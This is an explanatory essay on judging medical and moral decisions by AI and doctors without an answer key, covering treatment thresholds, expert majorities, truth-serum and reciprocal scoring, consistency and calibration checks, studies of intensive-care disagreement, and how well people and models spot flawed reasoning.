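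Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the original formula counts the same event twice when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent clot. The doctor should then compare the risk of the event with a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. For the drug above, that threshold would be 2.5% for Maria and 7.5% for David, so their values still matter.

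### Expert majorities

The most common proxy label is the majority view of a panel. A majority can be more accurate than the panel's individual members if they are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of five experts is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if all five learned from the same outdated guideline and are wrong about the same 30% of cases, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and all five agree even when they are wrong.

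Even a label that looks factual may be partly a convention. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a blood cancer diagnosed partly by the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Experienced specialists classify some borderline cells differently. Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree, neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. A majority vote gives a borderline cell a definite label, which hides the disagreement.

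When a decision depends on values, the vote also reflects the panel's own preferences. If three of five doctors weigh bleeds and clots as Maria does, the majority label at 20% risk is "treat", even for David.

### Matching the spread of opinion

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that scoring against the majority label can make an excellent model look poorly calibrated. Suppose 60 of 100 people give one answer and 40 give another. A model that predicts this split exactly has 60% confidence in the more popular answer. Scoring against the majority always counts that answer as right, so over many such questions the model would have 60% confidence and 100% accuracy, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.40.

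They demonstrated the effect on a dataset of sentence pairs in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. A predictor that reproduced the human votes had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language classifier, had a lower error, 0.14, although it chose the majority answer only 74% of the time.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities with the human votes on each question. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If people split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 80 to 20, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect predictions.

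The method needs many votes on each question and some way to tell real disagreement from careless answers. It also treats the distribution of opinion as the target, so if 90% of people share a misconception, the ideal model assigns 90% probability to it. A 60–40 split among doctors does not show whether a particular patient is more like Maria or David.

### Later outcomes and later endorsement

Outcomes work well for checking a risk estimate but not a single decision. Treating Maria is the right choice if her risk of having the disease is 20%, but 80 of 100 patients like her do not have it and would have been better off without the drug. Judging each decision by its result would count those 80 correct decisions as mistakes.

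Average results do better. With Maria's weights, treating the whole group gives a total gain of 20 × 9 − 80 × 1 = 100 units, which supports the policy. With David's weights, the same medical results give 20 × 7 − 80 × 3 = −100. A hospital that scores decisions by one-year survival has also chosen a weighting, which gives no weight to pain or time at home.

Another option is to ask patients afterwards whether they are glad of the choice. This assumes that their later judgement is the right one to use and that the treatment has not changed their values, and both assumptions can fail. People may come to terms with whatever happened to them. If 80% of patients endorse having had an operation and 80% of similar patients endorse having refused it, their endorsements don't show which choice was better. Patients who died also can't answer. If 20 of 100 patients die and 72 of the 80 survivors are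 satisfied, satisfaction in the survey is 90%, although only 72 of the original 100 endorsed the decision. A confident recommendation might also persuade patients that they chose well, and their answers would then seem to confirm it.

### Rewarding honest opinions

Economists have designed ways to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. The simplest pays people for giving the same answer as someone else, which can discourage experts from giving their most precise answer. In Lehmann's example, an expert who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture will do better by writing "lynx", because others are unlikely to know the exact species.

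Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, tries to remove this pressure to conform. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(x / y)

where x is the share of people who gave it and y is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of doctors recommend surgery when the average prediction was 25%, and 60% advise against it when the average prediction was 75%. Recommending surgery scores ln 1.6, or 0.47, and advising against it scores ln 0.8, or −0.22. The minority answer wins because it was more common than people expected.

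Under this rule, respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly if everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A doctor who favours surgery will then expect it to be more popular than other doctors predict. The method also requires many respondents, and they must be honest, because people who coordinate on false answers can score at least as well.

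Lehmann finds the evidence for these methods thin. In an experiment with a related method called peer prediction, participants soon learned to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid better, and a group on a flat fee was more truthful. In most tests of the truth serum, researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their reward but did not explain the scoring. This message alone makes answers more accurate, so those tests provide little evidence about the formula. Some direct evidence comes from an experiment in which participants saw only their scores and claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. Even if the truth serum worked perfectly, it would elicit what people honestly believe, which may be false.

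### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth should try to do the same.

The teams could also agree in less useful ways. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers show that only the careful answer remains an equilibrium if at least one person always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects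 careful work to lead to the same number.

They also say the method can fail if forecasters withhold private information, put in little effort, collude with a friend on the other team or expect others to be biased. Larger teams reduce the temptation to withhold information because someone on the other team is more likely to find it too. If each of 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

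To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that they would score its forecasts against actual outcomes, another that they would score its forecasts by closeness to those of a panel of proven forecasters, and a third that accuracy would not matter. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring by outcomes. On a second measure that covered the whole range of each forecast, scoring by outcomes did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51).

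However, the panel's members had strong records and the researchers rewarded them for accuracy against real outcomes, so participants had good reason to expect the panel to be close to the truth. Lehmann notes that this differs from two equally skilled groups predicting each other. The result does not show that the method would work if neither group had ever had outcomes to learn from, as is the case with purely normative questions.

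The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring similarly assumes that each forecaster receives a noisy signal centred on the truth. Her best strategy is to report that signal. If every signal were centred 100 million too low, the forecasters would have no way to notice and would still report what they see. The two teams would then agree on a number that is 100 million too low and receive high scores for it.

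### Consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for mistakes without needing to know the correct answers. They test whether a model's answers obey rules that any correct set of answers would obey. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would get better and then worse over time, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to their criminal record.

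Correcting inconsistent probabilities provably improves them, whatever the truth is. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a patient has a disease and, when asked separately, a 50% probability that the patient does not. The two should add up to 100%, and the nearest pair that does is 60% and 40%.

| | Squared error of 70% and 50% | Squared error of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 |
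| Patient does not have it | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The error falls by 0.02 in both cases. But if the patient does not have the disease, the corrected forecast is still poor.

Value judgements can be inconsistent too. A model that recommends a drug to David at 20% risk but not at 40%, with everything else unchanged, has made at least one mistake. The contradiction does not show which recommendation is wrong. If the model resolves it by recommending the drug at both levels, its recommendation at 20% is still wrong, because David's threshold is 30%.

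### Calibration from a trusted reference

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, prove a similar guarantee for improving a model that may be accurate but badly calibrated, using a reference model that must be calibrated but may be less accurate. Their method compares the two models' predictions on the same questions, without any correct answers, and finds the smallest adjustment to the first model that could be consistent with a calibrated reference.

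In their example, both models predict whether an investment will double in value. The model to be improved gives 10% for half the cases (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B), an average of 40%. The reference always gives 50%. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments double, so an average of 40% must be too low. With squared error, the smallest adjustment that corrects the average raises both predictions by ten points, to 20% and 80%. The table shows the effect on the average squared error for different true rates.

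| True rate in group A | True rate in group B | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.15 | 0.16 |

In the first three rows, half of all investments double, so the reference is calibrated and the error falls by exactly 0.01. The theorem guarantees that whenever the reference is calibrated, the expected loss falls by at least a fixed amount, which can be computed in advance. It does not guarantee that the adjusted model is calibrated or even useful. In the third row, the model's predictions are almost the reverse of the truth both before and after the adjustment. In the last row, 40% of investments double, so the reference is miscalibrated and the adjustment makes a perfectly calibrated model worse.

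An improvement can be guaranteed only if no possible truth would make both models calibrated at once. If some possible truth would, the models are "mutually calibrated" and the method changes nothing. Kong and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a slightly miscalibrated reference, as long as the gain from the adjustment exceeds a penalty for the reference's own error.

In their experiments, the researchers used pretrained models as references for the assistants built from them, since pretrained models are often better calibrated. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the adjustment reduced expected calibration error from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.253 to 0.134 for Llama 3.1 8B. The adjustment required no correct answers, but the researchers used them to confirm that the references were better calibrated. They recommend choosing a reference based on prior knowledge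 or a small labelled sample. A reference for the question of whether David should take the drug would have to be calibrated about what is right for patients like him, and establishing that requires information we don't have.

### Errors that every judge shares

Majority votes, the spread of opinion, the truth serum and reciprocal scoring all use only people's reports. A unanimous panel can be consistently wrong, like the thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high. If the panel's members would give the same reports whether they were right or had all made the same mistake, any score calculated from those reports would be the same in both cases.

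Agreement between machines has the same limit. In an experiment from *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers discussed a question and GPT-4o-mini acted as judge. When the advisers agreed, the judge adopted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases, so a mistake they shared would almost always have become the final answer.

The limit applies to errors that everyone shares, not all majority errors. If 40% of doctors favour surgery when the group expected 25%, the higher share may come from a minority who know something the others do not. The truth serum gives their answer a high score even though most doctors disagree. But if all doctors give the same answer and predict that everyone will, that answer scores ln(1/1) = 0 whether it is right or wrong.

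A defender of calibration without answers can reply that some errors shared by a unanimous panel are detectable because the panel contradicts itself. For example, every member might recommend an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it, but advise against it when told that 10% die. The two descriptions are equivalent, so each member must be wrong at least once, and we can know this without an outcome or a dissenting expert. A shared error still goes undetected if it is consistent with everything else the members say.

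Such errors are easy to construct. A doctor believes that David's risk is 40% when it is 20%. She puts 60% on his not having the disease, updates her beliefs correctly when test results arrive, and correctly applies his threshold of 30%. She therefore recommends the drug, which is the wrong choice, but no consistency check will find a fault. Following up enough similar patients would reveal that her risk estimates are too high. Another doctor has the right risk but gives every patient Maria's weights. He is just as consistent and also wrong about David. Asking David would reveal this error, but following up who has the disease never would.

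There may be nobody who knows which patient should get the last intensive-care bed. One doctor always gives it to the patient who is more likely to survive, and another to the patient who has waited longest. Both can apply their rule consistently for an entire career. A realist will say that at least one of them is often wrong. An anti-realist may answer that, once both have considered all the facts and arguments, there is no further fact for either to be wrong about.

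## Studies of clinical judgements that depend on values

Doctors who read the same patient's file often reach different decisions about intensive care. A language model usually gives the same answer each time it is asked about a clinical dilemma, even when doctors disagree about the case. Most studies of such decisions can show that an answer is contested but not that it is wrong.

### Doctors judging the same patients

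Intensivists, the specialists who run intensive-care units, often decide whether to start, limit or stop life-sustaining treatment. Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, gave 123 French intensivists the details of eight real patients with severe chronic disease. The doctors imagined each patient in septic shock, once from pneumonia and once after abdominal surgery, and answered ten questions about measures such as intubation and dialysis. Each measure they would forgo scored one point, and each they would partly limit scored half a point, for a total from 0 to 10.

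The average score was 4.9, and individual patients' averages ranged from 2.4 to 8.4. The doctors also disagreed about each patient, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.5 points. Differences between patients accounted for only 42% of the variation in scores, and the doctors' age, sex, religion and experience did not explain the rest.

Two weeks later, the doctors judged the same cases again, this time with the patients' advance directives, written statements of the treatment a person would want. The patients had prepared the directives after watching a video and talking at length with an intensivist. If the doctors had disagreed mainly because they did not know the patients' wishes, the directives should have made them agree more.

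The average score rose to 6.0, but the overall standard deviation stayed at about 2.8 points, and the share of variation due to differences between patients fell to 28%. Smirdec and colleagues measured spread relative to the average. This ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.46, but only because the average rose. They report that relative spread decreased for three patients, but the published figures imply that absolute spread grew for all three, in one case from 1.7 to 2.3 points.

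If the right decision is the one that fits the patient's wishes, two doctors who read the same directive and make opposite choices cannot both be right. The study cannot show which of them is wrong, because it compared the doctors only with one another. Researchers could have built a partial answer key by asking the patients who wrote the directives which decisions matched their wishes.

Chacko, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *The ICUPASS Study*, found a similar spread in admission decisions. They asked 83 hospital staff in the English West Midlands to rate, on a 10-point scale, how likely they would be to admit each of ten invented patients to intensive care. A separate panel of eight consultants had already sorted the cases into clear admissions, clear refusals and ambiguous ones. The table gives the median rating, with the width of the middle half of the ratings in brackets.

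| Panel's view of the cases | 47 senior doctors | 36 other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clear admission (4 cases) | 7 (4) | 7 (4) |
| Clear refusal (3 cases) | 2 (2) | 3 (6) |
| Ambiguous (3 cases) | 4 (4) | 5 (5) |

Chacko and colleagues write that the ambiguous cases produced the most disagreement. But among the senior doctors, the spread was just as wide for the clear admissions, and one clear admission had the widest spread of all ten cases. The panel had settled its own differences by majority and discussion. A researcher who used its verdicts as proxy labels would count the views of many experienced doctors as errors.

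The median rating fell from 5 to 3 when the researchers asked staff to imagine unlimited beds and nurses, which is hard to explain. Chacko and colleagues suggest that hospitals now use intensive care for patients whom a well-staffed ward could manage. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

Neither study shows how much of the disagreement comes from values. In the English survey, the most common reason for refusing admission was futility (32% of responses), which the survey defined as a judgement that intensive care would not change the outcome. That judgement is a forecast, and doctors' forecasts also differ. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, a Canadian survey, found that intensivists and general physicians made similar predictions as groups, but individuals within each group agreed poorly.

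A doctor may refuse admission because she expects the patient to die anyway, or because she thinks survival with severe disability is not worth weeks on a ventilator. Researchers could test the first belief against the outcomes of similar patients whom other doctors admit, but they could not use outcomes to test the second.

Interviews give more direct evidence that values matter. Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous (2020), in *Physician-related variability in end-of-life decisions*, interviewed 19 specialists from five Swedish units. The specialists reported that an outcome one doctor found acceptable could be unacceptable to another, and most knew that their own values might affect their decisions. Several feared that socially marginalised patients, especially people who misuse drugs, risked having their treatment limited. This would be a different problem from a difference in values, because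 if doctors agree that drug use should not count by itself, researchers could change only that detail in a case and treat any change in the decision as an error.

Nurses also notice differences between doctors. *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support* (Gresiuk and Joffe, 2011) reports a survey of four children's intensive-care units, in which 74% of 205 nurses disagreed that all the intensivists had the same threshold for suggesting to a family that treatment should be limited. The survey measured nurses' perceptions rather than doctors' decisions, and only half of the nurses replied.

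### Models asked the same dilemma ten times

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient to protect them from harm and respecting their wish not to be held. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed.

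Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered each of 50 cases once. In the median case they split 18 to 7, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of the votes. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers asked each model about each case ten times, at temperature 1. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82% of cases. A confidence check that required 90% agreement would therefore accept most of these recommendations without revealing that physicians disagree about them.

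The comparison is imperfect because it sets one model's agreement with itself against the agreement among 25 physicians, none of whom answered the same case twice. Individual physicians might also repeat themselves if asked again. Still, when the panel splits 18 to 7 on a case, two physicians drawn from it at random will disagree 42% of the time, whereas a patient who asks the same model for a second opinion will usually get the same recommendation.

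The models' consistency depended little on the exact wording. Chandak and colleagues rephrased the sentences about values in each case and retested three models. The models changed their recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences raised the figure to 23%. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options.

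The models' explanations usually discussed both sides of the dilemma. On average they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, with the two options weighted equally. A reader might not guess from these fairly balanced explanations that the models reached the same conclusion nearly every time.

This design can show that unanimity among a model's samples is a poor estimate of agreement among doctors. When the panel splits 18–7, a model that gives the same answer ten times agrees with at most 72% of the doctors. The design cannot show that a recommendation is wrong, because the researchers chose cases in which both options are defensible.

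### Whether entropy reveals a contested question

A model that nearly always gives the same answer could still vary slightly more on cases where physicians disagree. Chandak and colleagues tested this by correlating the entropy of each model's ten answers with the entropy of the physicians' votes. The correlation averaged −0.005 across models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Variation in a model's answers therefore gave almost no indication of whether physicians disagreed.

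Ten samples may be too few to detect a small difference. A model that chooses one option with a probability of either 97% or 99% will usually give ten identical answers, so the entropy calculated from those answers will be zero in both cases. Token probabilities would distinguish the two cases, with entropies of 0.13 and 0.06.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) uses token probabilities in this way. Katz prompts a model to rate an item on a scale such as 1 to 5, then calculates the entropy from the probability of each number, without having the model generate an answer. Entropy reportedly tended to indicate whether an item was truly ambiguous. But the study used tasks such as recognising figurative language or causal statements, where the doubt is about which category a text belongs to and can arise without any conflict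 of values.

The evidence is therefore mixed. Cole and colleagues found that answer probabilities did little to show whether a factual question was ambiguous, and the clinical result is no more encouraging. Applying Katz's method to the 50 dilemmas would show whether the models or the use of ten samples caused the failure. Even a signal that tracked disagreement perfectly would not show which decisions were wrong.

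### Priorities inferred from choices

Since a model's choices are consistent, they can reveal which values it tends to favour. Chandak and colleagues use four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They score each option +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. They then fit

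ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w_v × Δ_v

where p is how often the model chooses the first option, Δ_v is the difference between the options' scores on value v, and w_v is the weight to estimate. Suppose the first option prevents harm but violates autonomy, and the second does the opposite, so that Δ is +2 for nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, and the model should choose the first option 23% of the time. A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

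Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, and between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These four models were further from the group profile than 95% of individual physicians. The other eight fell within the physicians' range, and the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. A second model might therefore weight the values differently, but someone would still have to choose between the two recommendations.

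The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on how people score the options. When eight physicians scored the options again, pairs of them gave the same score 59% of the time. With the new scores, the top value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians was more stable.

A low weight on autonomy is not an error in itself. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and there is no particular reason to treat their average as correct. For a patient who cares most about making her own choices, a model with a 10% weight on autonomy may often give the wrong advice, but the study included no real patients, so it could not compare the recommendations with patients' values.

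### The same facts from two points of view

A model's priorities can also change with the role a user assigns it. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024, New England Journal of Medicine) discusses the case of a short boy who has low levels of growth hormone with no clear cause. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, GPT-4 recommended hormone treatment when asked to answer as a children's endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing treatment when asked to take the view of a health insurer's representative.

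Part of the disagreement over such cases is factual, because experts differ on how low the hormone level must be to count as a deficiency. The rest concerns what the treatment is worth. A boy may think even a chance of growing 2 centimetres taller justifies two years of daily injections, while an insurer may not.

This example illustrates a limit of repeated sampling, although GPT-4 is an old model and one example does not show how often a role changes the advice. Suppose a model recommends treatment in all ten samples as an endocrinologist and refuses it in all ten as an insurer. Entropy is zero within each role but 0.69 nats across all twenty answers. Someone who tests only one role would see no sign that the recommendation depends on the role. The change does not prove that either answer is wrong, because the two prompts ask for different points of view.

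### A cautious forecast after a brain haemorrhage

In some clinical studies, the outcome is known but it is still open which errors matter most. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) covers patients who had bled from a burst artery in the brain. Some of these patients lose blood supply to part of the brain days later (delayed cerebral ischaemia). GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive-care specialists rated each patient's risk of this as low, moderate or high, using data from the first day, then adding the third day and then the fifth.

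The main analysis covered 201 patients, of whom 60 developed the complication. Discrimination was similar, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 for the model and 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists. The model falsely reassured fewer patients than the specialists did, because it rated fewer of the 60 as low risk. It also rated fewer of the patients who stayed well as low risk. The counts below come from the published percentages.

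| | GPT-5.5 | First specialist | Second specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low risk, of the 60 who developed the complication | 2 to 7 | 7 to 9 | 10 to 14 |
| Rated low risk, of the 141 who did not (average) | about 43 | about 75 | about 75 |

Ay and colleagues attribute the difference to a more cautious threshold. The specialists could also have falsely reassured fewer patients by giving fewer low ratings. The drawback of caution is over-triage, which here means more scans and closer monitoring for patients who do not need them.

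Averaged over the three stages, the model falsely reassured about 4 fewer patients than the first specialist and 8 fewer than the second, but it withheld a low rating from about 32 more patients who stayed well than either specialist did. Its ratings are therefore better than both specialists' if falsely reassuring one patient is more than about eight times as bad as monitoring one patient unnecessarily, and worse than both if it is less than about four times as bad. Between those values, the model does better than the second specialist but not the first. As with the treatment threshold, the outcomes do not determine how much worse one error is than the other.

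The number of falsely reassured patients fell from 7 when the model had one day of data to 2 when it had five. Part of this improvement may not reflect better prediction, because 16 of the 60 patients already had documented signs of the complication by the fifth day. When the researchers excluded those patients, the model's AUROC barely changed between the first stage (0.706) and the last (0.710).

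Stated confidence did not help identify the mistakes. It averaged 74.0 to 74.6% on correct predictions and about 73% on wrong ones. About a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong, which is close to what a calibrated model would show if most of those confidence figures were just above 75%, so the problem is mainly poor discrimination between correct and wrong predictions. Repeating the question would not have revealed much either. On 20 patients tested three times each, agreement between the model's risk ratings was 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

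Unlike the dilemmas, this design can show that risk estimates are wrong, because a panel that did not know the predictions decided who had developed the complication. But the panel still had to use some judgement. It settled disagreements by majority vote and could not classify another 15 patients.

### People reading flawed moral reasoning

Readers can still check the reasoning behind a verdict when there is no answer key. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this with moral questions in *Critical or Compliant?*. They took 400 everyday scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, from a collection that labels actions as morally acceptable or unacceptable. A model wrote a step-by-step explanation for each verdict. The researchers left some explanations intact and put one flaw into each of the others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing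 a detail.

Each of 800 online participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

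About 61% of readers missed the omissions. Some of the 39% who reported an error may have been guessing, since 15.5% reported one in sound explanations. Readers who missed a flaw of any kind rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12 on average, almost the same as readers of sound explanations. This doesn't show that they trusted the flawed reasoning, because even sound explanations scored below the midpoint of 4 for trust. Still, in 27.5% of the omission trials, the reader missed the flaw and rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher.

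Readers seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed with the verdict. When a sound explanation led to the verdict on the label, 4% of readers reported an error, compared with 27% when it led to the opposite verdict. Detection of omissions also rose, from 31% to 48%, but the gap between flawed and sound explanations shrank from 27 points to 21. Readers who disagreed with the verdict reported more errors but were no better at telling explanations with omissions from sound ones.

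The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with hedges such as "might", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident phrases such as "without doubt". These percentages appear to include sound explanations, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. According to Park and colleagues, the effect was strongest for omissions, which readers already found hardest to notice. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

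The researchers inserted the flaws, so they know which explanations are flawed, but the labels for the moral verdicts record only what annotators agreed on and cannot show that a verdict is morally wrong. Omissions are less clear-cut than contradictions, because a reader may accept an explanation with a missing step if the step seems too obvious to state. The participants were online workers judging social situations, so doctors reading about their own patients might do better or worse.

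It is also unclear how common omissions are in ordinary model output. Park and colleagues found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations across six models in one analysis, but in another they found an error of any kind in only 23% of explanations from GPT-5.2, one of the six.

Like people, models that checked the explanations missed omissions more often than contradictions. Six models detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a test that repeated the check five times per explanation, only 42% of omissions were detected even once, while every contradiction was detected all five times.

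More specific instructions helped the checker find omissions. It detected 31% of them when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the possible types of flaw, with a false-alarm rate of 20% on sound explanations in both cases. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checker also flagged half of the sound explanations.
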